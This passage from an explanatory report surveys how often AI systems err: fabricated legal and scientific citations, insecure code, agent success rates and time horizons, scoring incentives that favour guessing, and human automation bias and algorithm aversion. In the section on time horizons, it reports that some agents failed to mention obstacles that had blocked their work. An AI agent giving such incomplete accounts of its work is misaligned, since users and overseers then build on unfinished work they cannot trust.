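These rates cover more than invented cases, because Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. Lexis+ AI made one error that a lawyer would have missed by checking only whether the case existed: it applied an abortion standard from a real Supreme Court decision that the court had since overruled.

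A tool can also keep its hallucination rate down by answering less. Ask Practical Law AI, the other Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated about half as often as Westlaw's tool but gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent of the queries. Lexis+ AI answered 65 per cent of the queries accurately, and Westlaw's tool answered 42 per cent accurately.

The queries were meant to expose weaknesses, and some contained false assumptions for the tool to correct, so the error rate on a lawyer's ordinary questions may have been lower. The test dates from May 2024, and the companies have since changed their products but have not eliminated the problem. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

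Newer tests measure different things, and none is a direct repeat. The most favourable to AI is Vals AI's *VLAIR*, from October 2025, which put 200 American legal research questions to three specialised products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that all four AI products outscored the lawyers, and that the specialised ones were only slightly ahead of ChatGPT. Lexis and Westlaw did not take part. The comparison with lawyers is useful because a tool that is wrong on one question in five could still be more accurate than the person who would otherwise have answered, and most audits, including the one by Magesh and colleagues, give no human error rate.

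In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026), Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli used 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code to test eight retrieval systems that researchers had built. A system that used GPT-5 had the lowest rates of unsupported claims. On data protection, only 1.5 per cent of its claims lacked support in the evidence, but it made about 18 claims per answer, and 20 per cent of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. On the civil code, 8 per cent of its answers did. The worst-performing system on either subject had unsupported claims in 48 per cent of its answers.

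Those numbers need some caution. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate, which is supposed to count only claims that the evidence contradicts. For the GPT-5 system on the civil code, it is 16.6 per cent, twice the ordinary rate. A stricter count of the same errors cannot be higher than the ordinary one, so the two rates may not be based on the same comparison.

In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft the same 92 legal documents, then checked more than 8,000 case citations for fakes. A citation failed if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference number. The failure rate was about 25 per cent for early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23 per cent for the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1.

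The models averaged about 11 citations per document, so even a small error rate per citation creates a larger risk for the whole document. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have a 12 per cent chance of containing at least one bad citation at the GPT-4o rate, and a 49 per cent chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Liu and colleagues conclude that newer models do not consistently hallucinate less. The newest model they tested came out in late 2025, so this finding does not contradict Charlotin's view that better models explain the fall in cases during 2026.

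Demir tested what models do when the right answer is missing. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several statements described the ruling in a case the passage cited. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct statement with one from another case, and the models could answer "none of these". Six generative models still chose a wrong statement, at rates ranging from 38 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86 per cent (the much older GPT-4o-mini). These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones might do better.

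Demir also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev chose a wrong statement in only 30 per cent of the altered questions, but its caution also led it to answer "none of these" in 26 per cent of the questions where the correct statement was among the options. A lawyer may prefer this, since an unnecessary search takes some time but a false citation can end up in court.

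### Invented references in research papers

Language models also invent scientific references, and at much higher rates than people usually find in published papers. *GhostCite* (2026) found that between 14 and 95 per cent of the references produced by 13 models were invalid, depending on the model. For GPT-5, 51 per cent were invalid. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (August 2026) checked 300 medical references from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 and found that 28 per cent did not exist and 55 per cent contained some inaccuracy.

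Newer models do not always invent fewer references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the share of invented references fell from 45 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 11 per cent for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Models with web access still invent references, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

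Authors can delete invented references before they publish, and many references never came from a model. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to see how many invented ones were published. They searched for each title in two large scholarly indexes, then searched Google Scholar for any they hadn't found. Some real references can't be found this way because of odd formatting or obscure publishers, so Zhao and colleagues used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to AI.

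| Collection | Main content | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | Social science and law preprints | 1.91% |
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics and computing preprints | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers had only a few, mixed in with real ones, which suggests that authors were accepting some of a model's suggestions without checking them. Review did not reliably catch the invented references. Among bioRxiv preprints that were later published, 85 per cent of them were still there in the published versions.

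The method cannot prove that a model invented any particular reference, and something else could have raised the failure rate after 2022. But papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI use also had more untraceable references, so AI is probably the main cause.

A second audit, by Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University, found the same upward trend in biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the audit's automated checker was correct on 91 per cent of the references it flagged.

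The two audits produced very different estimates of how common invented references are. Topaz and colleagues' figure of one in 458 papers is about 0.2 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one invented reference had risen by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection, and even the smallest rise is about nine times Topaz and colleagues' figure. Part of the reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues examined only references with a PubMed identifier, a limitation that Practical Neurology points out. A model that makes up a paper may not supply an identifier for it. Topaz and colleagues also did not estimate how many fakes their checker missed, so their figure is best treated as a minimum.

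There are known cases of invented material in government and consultancy reports, but no comparable rates. In 2025, reporters found fake citations in a high-profile American government report on children's health. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) described numerous AI hallucinations in a report by the consultancy KPMG. Zhao and colleagues argue that invented material is probably more common in such reports than in science, because the reports have no equivalent of a citation index and fewer people check them. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it.

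### Defects in AI-written code

People can run code to see whether it works, which they can't do with a legal argument. But a program can do what its user asked and still be insecure or hard to maintain.

For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the software security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks. In 45 per cent of cases, the code contained a known type of security weakness. Newer models wrote working code more often than older ones, but their code was no more secure. Veracode had picked tasks that a programmer could complete in either a safe or an unsafe way, so the figure is a poor guide to how much AI-written code is insecure overall. Veracode also sells tools for finding such weaknesses.

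CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source software for its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025). It found an average of 10.8 issues in changes written with AI and 6.5 in those written without it. The comparison is useful, but nobody randomly assigned the work, so AI may have received different kinds of tasks.

Code that passes automated tests may still not be ready to use. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' automated tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but METR judged that none of it was good enough to merge as submitted. Common faults included missing documentation and too few new tests.

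All these figures come from models that companies have since replaced. By November 2026, METR was reporting that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so current defect rates are probably lower, at least for functional errors. Security flaws may not have fallen in the same way, because in Veracode's test, models that were better at programming had not written safer code.

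### Whole projects and time horizons

Clients increasingly give an AI agent a whole project and review only the finished work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* to measure how well this works. They took 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis, and gave AI agents the same briefs and files. Human evaluators judged whether each result was at least as good as the freelancer's.

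In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Many failures were easy to see, such as files that would not open, videos that stopped early, or a house that looked different from one drawing to the next. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21 per cent.

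This is a very large improvement in thirteen months, and someone who gave up on agents in 2025 would now have a badly outdated view of them. But a client who gave these projects to the best model would still receive work below the professional standard nearly six times in ten. The index does not measure how far that work falls short, and some of it may need only small corrections.

METR instead measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It records how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests whether a model can complete them. Models generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder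 to measure* (2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails at half of tasks of that length, so a user can't safely leave it to work for 27 hours. The 50 per cent point is a sensible way to compare capabilities because the data fix the curve most firmly there, but few employers would call someone who failed at half of their assignments dependable.

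The curve can be used to estimate how much shorter the tasks would have to be. Its usual form is:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon, roughly the ratio METR found in 2025, then *k* is about 0.86. With a horizon of 27 hours, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about five and a half hours, and 99 per cent on tasks of about eight minutes. The eight-minute figure is only an illustration, because it extends the curve far beyond where the data are strongest. Still, the task length a user can depend on may be a small fraction of the 50 per cent horizon.

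The horizon also averages over different tasks, so it cannot show whether a model consistently solves the same half of the 27-hour tasks or has an even chance on each.

The harm a failure does depends on whether the agent reports it. If an agent says it couldn't finish because a file was missing, the user can supply the file and start again, but a user who isn't told may build on incomplete work. OpenAI tested for such omissions before releasing two models in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work.

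OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. Because the improvement depends partly on those instructions, people who use the same models in other software may not get it. They would have to compare the finished work with the original request, since the agent's summary might not mention what is missing.

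## Why failures are uneven and often go unnoticed

GPT-6 Astra did work of professional standard on only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but it got 49 out of 50 theoretical physics calculations right, which most people would find far harder. The calculations, from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), were unpublished and drawn from current research. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less, and Astra's cost averaged under $3 per calculation.

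### Calculations and whole research projects

Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, which were hard to guess. The one problem Astra missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either. The researchers initially marked several of Astra's other answers wrong, but the experts who had supplied those problems then found mistakes in their own solutions. The researchers ran the test once, so Astra's true success rate on problems like these could be from about 89 to nearly 100 per cent.

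In all 50 problems, a physicist had already framed the question, and known techniques were enough to answer it. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested whole projects instead. Physicists wrote 56 tasks based on their own research, and each had originally taken them at least two weeks. The agent had up to ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, produce results and write a paper. It passed only if its numbers were right and the paper met every requirement the physicist considered essential. Astra passed 23 per cent of its runs, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 27 per cent.

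The strict grading explains part of the drop. Astra's numbers were right in 39 per cent of runs, but many of those runs failed on another requirement. The chance of at least one fault grows with the number of requirements, as it does with the number of citations in a legal brief.

Physicists also read the records of 168 Astra runs, done at a slightly lower effort setting, to find out what had gone wrong. Of the 143 runs marked as failures, 48 per cent showed reasoning that wasn't rigorous enough and 34 per cent showed poor physical intuition. Missing knowledge of physics was less common. In one typical failure, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not expose the mistake. The graders also wrongly failed nine of the runs.

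Astra's successes were fairly consistent. In the main test, its 39 passes came from 17 tasks, an average of 2.3 passes in three attempts at each. Opus 5.5 passed more often but less consistently, with 46 passes spread over 25 tasks, an average of 1.8 in three. A physicist could therefore learn which projects to give Astra more easily than which to give Opus.

Astra also scores lower on student problems than on research calculations. On *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems that now includes newer models, it gets about 91 per cent overall and 80 per cent in optics. Chandra and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that some physics benchmarks are graded inaccurately, which may explain some of the difference. A gap of a few points between two tests therefore means little, but the gap between 98 and 23 per cent is too large to attribute to grading errors.

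### Facts that follow no pattern

Fabrication and failed projects have different explanations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace fabrication to two stages of model development. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns which statements are likely from a very large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show that the model would make errors even if all of that text were true.

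Their proof compares writing a true statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is true. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If it judges badly, it is giving too much probability to false statements, and it will sometimes write them. Roughly:

rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging

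The judging test contains equal numbers of true and false statements, so a model that judges no better than chance is wrong half the time. This implies that it will be wrong almost every time it writes. The full formula subtracts two terms, which are small when a question has many possible wrong answers and the model's probabilities fit the training text well.

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that make it easy to judge. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help in working out another's. A model can still learn Einstein's birthday because it appears many times in the training text, but an obscure person's may appear only once, in an obituary, or never. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

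The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate how often a model will get facts wrong. If many facts appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all, and the model can only guess at those. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The estimate does not apply directly to a finished product, which may search the web or decline to answer.

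Models probably get court citations and journal references wrong for the same reason. The training data contains enough of them for a model to learn the format, but the format does not show which number belongs to which case. The model can therefore produce a citation that looks right but refers to nothing. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different plausible title, and all three were wrong.

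The answer to a physics calculation follows from rules, and an agent can write a program to test it. The formulas needed for the calculation may also appear in many papers. Astra solved 46 of the 50 problems even without web search, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

Errors also have causes other than rare facts. Language models process text in chunks that often span several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contained two or three Ds, when it contains one. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text and make mistakes on questions unlike any in that text. Better reasoning can fix the letter counting, but it cannot supply a birthday that the model never learned. The model has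 to look that up or respond that it doesn't know.

### Why models guess

Developers could train a model to say "I don't know", but they have had limited success, which Kalai and colleagues attribute partly to the way benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. If a model guesses on 1,000 questions and is right 20 per cent of the time, it scores 200 points despite making 800 errors, while a model that always abstains makes no errors and scores zero.

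Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. The expected score for guessing is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points for 75 per cent (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90 per cent. If a model is 80 per cent sure, guessing at the 75 per cent threshold earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. At the 90 per cent threshold, guessing loses 1 point on average, so it should abstain.

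The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove that scoring is the main reason fabrication persists. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. Later results show that models differ greatly in how much they guess. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces a family of Arabic-centred models, reports that they usually abstain on factual questions they can't answer correctly. In its comparison, most of the other open models and two of the three leading commercial models nearly always guess.

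A model that abstains often can make fewer errors but also give fewer right answers. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests how well agents interpret satellite images. On questions that required a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 58.5 per cent of runs and was right in 98.0 per cent of the rest. GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, abstained in 8.1 per cent and was right in 77.9 per cent of the rest. Over all runs, Sol was therefore right 72 per cent of the time and wrong 20 per cent, while Astra was right 41 per cent of the time and wrong less than 1 per cent. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, Sol scores higher until the penalty for an error reaches about 1.6 points. Sol is the better choice for a rough first look at the images, but Astra is better when someone will act on the answer without checking it.

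Models sometimes abstain for reasons other than recognising the limits of their knowledge. When Astra abstained on *EarthRecord*'s recognition questions, it had usually not looked at an image. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science, Astra declined 63 per cent of questions even though the right answer was among the options. Replacing that answer with a wrong one raised its abstention rate by only 11 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra almost never declined when the right answer was available. These rates seem to reflect a model's general caution more than whether it could have answered the question.

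### The errors that users notice

An error can lower a user's trust only if the user finds out about it. The error rate that a person experiences is therefore roughly:

noticed error rate = true error rate × chance of noticing an error

Suppose an assistant gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong and its user notices only two of those errors. The assistant will seem 98 per cent accurate when it is 90 per cent accurate, so a user who judges it by experience will trust it too much. The user's vigilance also does little to protect them, because they still accept eight wrong answers.

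Users who judge two systems by the errors they notice can even rank them in the wrong order. If a second assistant is wrong 4 per cent of the time and the user spots 80 per cent of its errors, its noticed error rate is 3.2 per cent. It will seem worse than the first assistant although it makes fewer than half as many errors. If a new version makes half as many errors but the user is twice as likely to spot each one, the user will see no improvement.

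The formula leaves out false alarms, where a user takes a right answer for a wrong one. If users did this with 1 per cent of the right answers in the first example, it would add 0.9 points to the noticed error rate. Experts make this mistake too. Physicists initially marked correct answers from Astra as wrong, then discovered their error.

### How often people open the sources

One way to catch an error is to open the source. Four published figures for how often people do this range from 1 to 42 per cent, largely because they count different things. Three come from surveys by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford: *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) and the *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). The fourth comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely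 to click on links* (2025), which used the recorded browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025.

| Source | Who or what is counted | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | Everyone surveyed in 27 markets | Say they always or often click through from a chatbot to news sources | 4% |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | People who use chatbots for news | Say they always or often click through to news sources | 42% |
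| Reuters Institute, 2025 | People in six countries who had seen an AI search answer in the past week | Say they always or often click its links | 33% |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Visits to Google pages with an AI summary | Recorded click on a source in the summary | 1% |

The 42 per cent and 4 per cent figures describe the same behaviour. Only about 9 per cent of people in the 27 markets used chatbots for news, and 42 per cent of that group is about 4 per cent of everyone. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) puts the 4 per cent in the same sentence as a figure for active users, which makes it read as if only 4 per cent of users clicked. People who use chatbots for news report clicking through about as often (42 per cent) as people who use search engines for news (44 per cent).

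People probably click on sources less often than they report. If a third of people clicked a source in even half of their searches, and searched as much as everyone else, at least 16 per cent of visits would lead to a click. Pew recorded 1 per cent, or about 9 per cent if clicks on ordinary search results count too. The Reuters Institute describes its 2025 survey as broadly in line with tracking data, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures. Pew checked for clicks on no more than three cited links per summary and covered only one country, so it may have missed some clicks, but surely not enough to explain the difference.

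Pew also found that people clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits with a summary and 15 per cent of visits without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a paper on the same analysis, cautions that this does not show summaries reduce clicks. Google shows summaries more often for questions, for instance, and someone with a quick question may not want to read a whole page anyway.

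Chatbot users may check references somewhat more than people reading search summaries do. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which ChatGPT had the highest rates of any system tested, about 12 per cent for clicking on references and about 22 per cent for hovering over them. Participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, and they were generally satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

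Some people click through to sources for reasons other than checking the answer. Among chatbot users who click through to news sources, 51 per cent say they want more detail and 44 per cent say they want to verify the story. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 46 per cent of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20 per cent of those who distrusted the answers. People may click mainly to read more about an answer they already believe, or they may come to trust the answers because the sources support them. In either case, many people who distrust the answers rarely look at the sources, so they are unlikely to find out when an answer is right.

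The mere presence of links may reassure people. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots told to cite sources gave at least one link in 85 to 98 per cent of their answers about the news. As with Google's health overviews, the links were a poor guide to accuracy.

### When users learn the error

People may miss an error even when they could spot it without checking a source. Automation bias is the tendency to make mistakes by following a machine's wrong suggestions. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) tested whether people keep making such mistakes after the machine's suggestions stop.

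In one experiment, 86 medical students diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. A majority of one colour meant that the patient had the disease, and a majority of the other meant that the patient did not. After practising, half the students classified 60 images with advice from what they believed was an AI system, and the other half did so without help. The advice was right for 50 images but wrong for all ten that had 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right. Everyone then classified 25 more images without advice.

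| Type of image | Stage | Students given AI advice | Students without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% dark, 60% light | With advice available | 35% wrong | 1% wrong |
| 40% dark, 60% light | After the advice ended | 26% wrong | 1% wrong |
| Half dark, half light | After the advice ended | 76% chose the AI's wrong label | 39% chose that label |

The students without advice got 99 per cent of the critical images right, so the task was easy. Those with advice had the same rule and images in front of them, but followed the wrong advice about a third of the time. Many then made the same error on their own and extended it to evenly split images, which the AI had never labelled. On the other images they did slightly better than the students without advice, so they may have learned from the good advice as well as the bad.

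The errors do not seem to have reduced trust. Students who had received the faulty advice rated AI advice on health as no less trustworthy than the other students did. With only 43 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest loss of trust. Vicente and colleagues had also kept the wrong advice out of the first ten images to avoid arousing suspicion early.

The students rejected the wrong advice about two-thirds of the time, so many of them must have noticed a problem. Those who made more errors on the critical images tended to rate the AI as more accurate, with a correlation of 0.51. The formula for noticed errors would predict this, since people who miss errors have less reason to lower their opinion of the AI. The effect could also run the other way, if students who trusted the AI from the start looked less carefully at the images.

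The experiment used an artificial task, and real doctors get some feedback from their patients' progress. But Vicente and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which wrong AI recommendations about antidepressants made specialists' decisions less accurate than they were without AI. If users also absorb a system's errors, they will become less likely to notice those errors the longer they use it, because they will be checking its output against the same wrong rule, just as the physics agent tested its result against its own mistaken assumption.

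### Why reliance persists despite known failures

Someone can know that AI invents court cases and still rely on it every day without being irrational. Checking takes time, and it is worth doing only when:

error rate × cost of an error > cost of checking

Suppose an assistant is wrong 10 per cent of the time, an error wastes ten minutes and a check takes three. Even if checking always finds the error, the user saves time by skipping the check, because errors waste only one minute per answer on average. People who told the Reuters Institute why they trusted AI search answers often mentioned speed, and one said the answer was "usually close to what I'm looking for". Many also said they checked answers on health or politics, where an error could do them more harm.

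Users check too little when they rely on the error rate they have noticed instead of the true one. If an error would waste an hour and 10 per cent of answers are wrong, skipping the check loses six minutes on average, so a three-minute check is worthwhile. A user who has noticed errors in only 2 per cent of answers will estimate the loss at 1.2 minutes and skip the check. They will then keep missing most of the errors and see little reason to start checking.

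News of other people's failures may not change this. Users cannot work out an error rate for their own task from a count of court cases, but a hundred apparently good answers seem to provide one. They could get a much better estimate by thoroughly checking a random sample of answers, including ones that look fine. If the true error rate were 10 per cent, 20 such checks would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

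## How an observed error changes trust in the same system

In some experiments, people abandoned a forecasting model after watching it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than they were. In others, people's beliefs about an AI system hardly changed when it failed. To judge whether either reaction is too strong or too weak, researchers need a standard for how much an error should change trust.

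### A running count as the benchmark

The usual standard is the Beta-Binomial model, which treats a belief about accuracy as a count of past successes and failures. Someone whose belief rests on eight right answers and two wrong ones expects 80 per cent accuracy. One more wrong answer would lower that to about 73 per cent (8 out of 11), while one more right answer would raise it to about 82 per cent (9 out of 11).

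The failure lowers the belief by seven points, while a success would raise it by less than two. A person can therefore react more strongly to failures than to successes without being biased against machines, because a failure is more surprising when the system is usually right. The belief also recovers slowly. After the third failure, it takes four right answers in a row to return to 80 per cent.

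The longer a system's record, the less one new error changes its expected accuracy. One more failure lowers expected accuracy from 80 to 79.2 per cent after 80 successes and 20 failures, but only to 79.9 per cent after 800 successes and 200 failures.

People also have beliefs about systems they have never used, and they may hold these beliefs firmly or loosely. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, write the model in a form that allows for this:

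expected accuracy = (*S* × *p* + *c*) ÷ (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Here *p* is the starting belief, *S* is the number of observations that belief is worth, and *c* and *f* are the numbers of correct and failed answers seen since. To estimate *S*, the researchers asked participants what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. In the model, the two beliefs differ by 1 ÷ (*S* + 1), so someone who would go up to 82 per cent or down to 73 per cent has an *S* of about 10.

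In the model, the system's accuracy stays the same and all errors are alike. When those assumptions are wrong, a bigger reaction may be reasonable. If the supplier has just replaced the software, old successes should count for less. If an error could kill someone, a single error may be enough reason to stop using a system that is usually right.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. It reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In the first, participants played a business school admissions officer and predicted the class percentiles of real past students from application details such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

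The experiment began with 15 practice forecasts. One group saw the model's forecasts, another made their own, and a third did both. All three saw the true results. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect when the task was to rank American states by airline passengers, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. Seeing the human's forecasts did not significantly reduce how often people chose the human, although the human forecasters did worse than the model in every experiment. Their average error was 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in forecasts about students and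 90 to 97 per cent larger in the airline task.

Many people rejected the model even after seeing it do better. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of practice forecasts, and the model did better for 610 of them. In the four experiments that allowed the comparison, people who had seen the model do better were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its forecasts, though in one of the four the difference could be due to chance. In the first experiment, rejecting the model cost participants money, since its forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 and their own $1.38.

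### Whether people became too pessimistic

These experiments compare people who saw no forecasts with people who saw 10 or 15, so they do not measure the reaction to a single error. The model's forecasts were also often far from the truth. In the first experiment, they missed the students' true positions by about 23 percentiles on average. Some loss of confidence was therefore reasonable, and the participants' own estimates help show whether it went too far.

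| What participants estimated | Had seen no forecasts | Had seen only this forecaster | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's student forecasts within 5 percentiles | 47% | 28% | 18% |
| Own student forecasts within 5 percentiles | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| States the model would rank perfectly, out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| States they would rank perfectly, out of 50 | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| Model's average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
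| Own average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

In the first four rows, people lowered expectations that had been far too high but remained too optimistic. They lowered their estimates of the model's performance more than estimates of their own, but they had also started with higher expectations for the model. On these measures, seeing the forecasts made their trust better calibrated.

The model's average error in ranking states is an exception. People who had seen both forecasters estimated it at 6.5 ranks, which was less accurate than the control group's estimate of 5.1. They estimated their own average error at 8.3 ranks, so they still believed the model was better than they were, but they underestimated its advantage by about half.

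People's choices are harder to defend than their beliefs, because many did not choose the forecaster they expected to do better. Among people who expected the model to rank more states perfectly than they would, 63 per cent of those who had not seen its forecasts chose it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human also chose the human. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that participants' confidence ratings may not fully capture how much they disliked a model they had seen err.

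Beliefs about whether a system can learn may also affect how much people trust it after an error. Participants rated the model better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but rated people better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If a system can't learn, its errors will continue, so each one is a stronger reason to stop relying on it.

### Systems that visibly improve

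*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested that explanation with 452 people. Participants played a call centre manager estimating the number of calls per day. They made practice estimates for eight days, then a ninth estimate that determined their bonus. For the ninth day they also received advice, attributed to either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software".

During practice, some participants had no advisor, some saw an advisor whose error stayed at around 5.5 per cent, and some saw one whose error fell from 12 per cent in the first round to 4.5 per cent in the eighth. The human and software advisors gave identical advice. The weights in the table show how far participants moved from their first answer towards the advice.

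| Experience with the advisor | Weight on the human's advice | Weight on the software's advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Saw errors, no improvement | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Saw errors, clear improvement | 54.9% | 63.6% |

Seeing the software err without improving nearly halved the weight people gave it, but they gave much more weight to software that improved. The improving software was slightly less accurate over the eight rounds, with an average error of 6.3 per cent, so its overall record cannot explain the difference. The evidence that people treated the software worse than the human is weaker, because the gap between 64.2 and 39.9 per cent in the middle row was only marginally significant.

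These figures also raise doubts about whether people overreacted. Berger and colleagues made the advisor about as accurate as the people in an earlier trial, whose average error was 5.5 per cent. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, it is best to average them, giving the advice a weight of 50 per cent. By that standard, people gave too much weight to software they hadn't seen in action (74.6 per cent) and somewhat too little to software that erred without improving (39.9 per cent). They also gave too much weight to the human advisor who didn't improve.

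Later work also suggests that improvement matters. In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) report experiments with 905 people, whose preference for humans over AI in tattoo design, law, logistics and sales fell significantly when both humans and AI improved. Control may also help. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

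### Severe, late and confident errors

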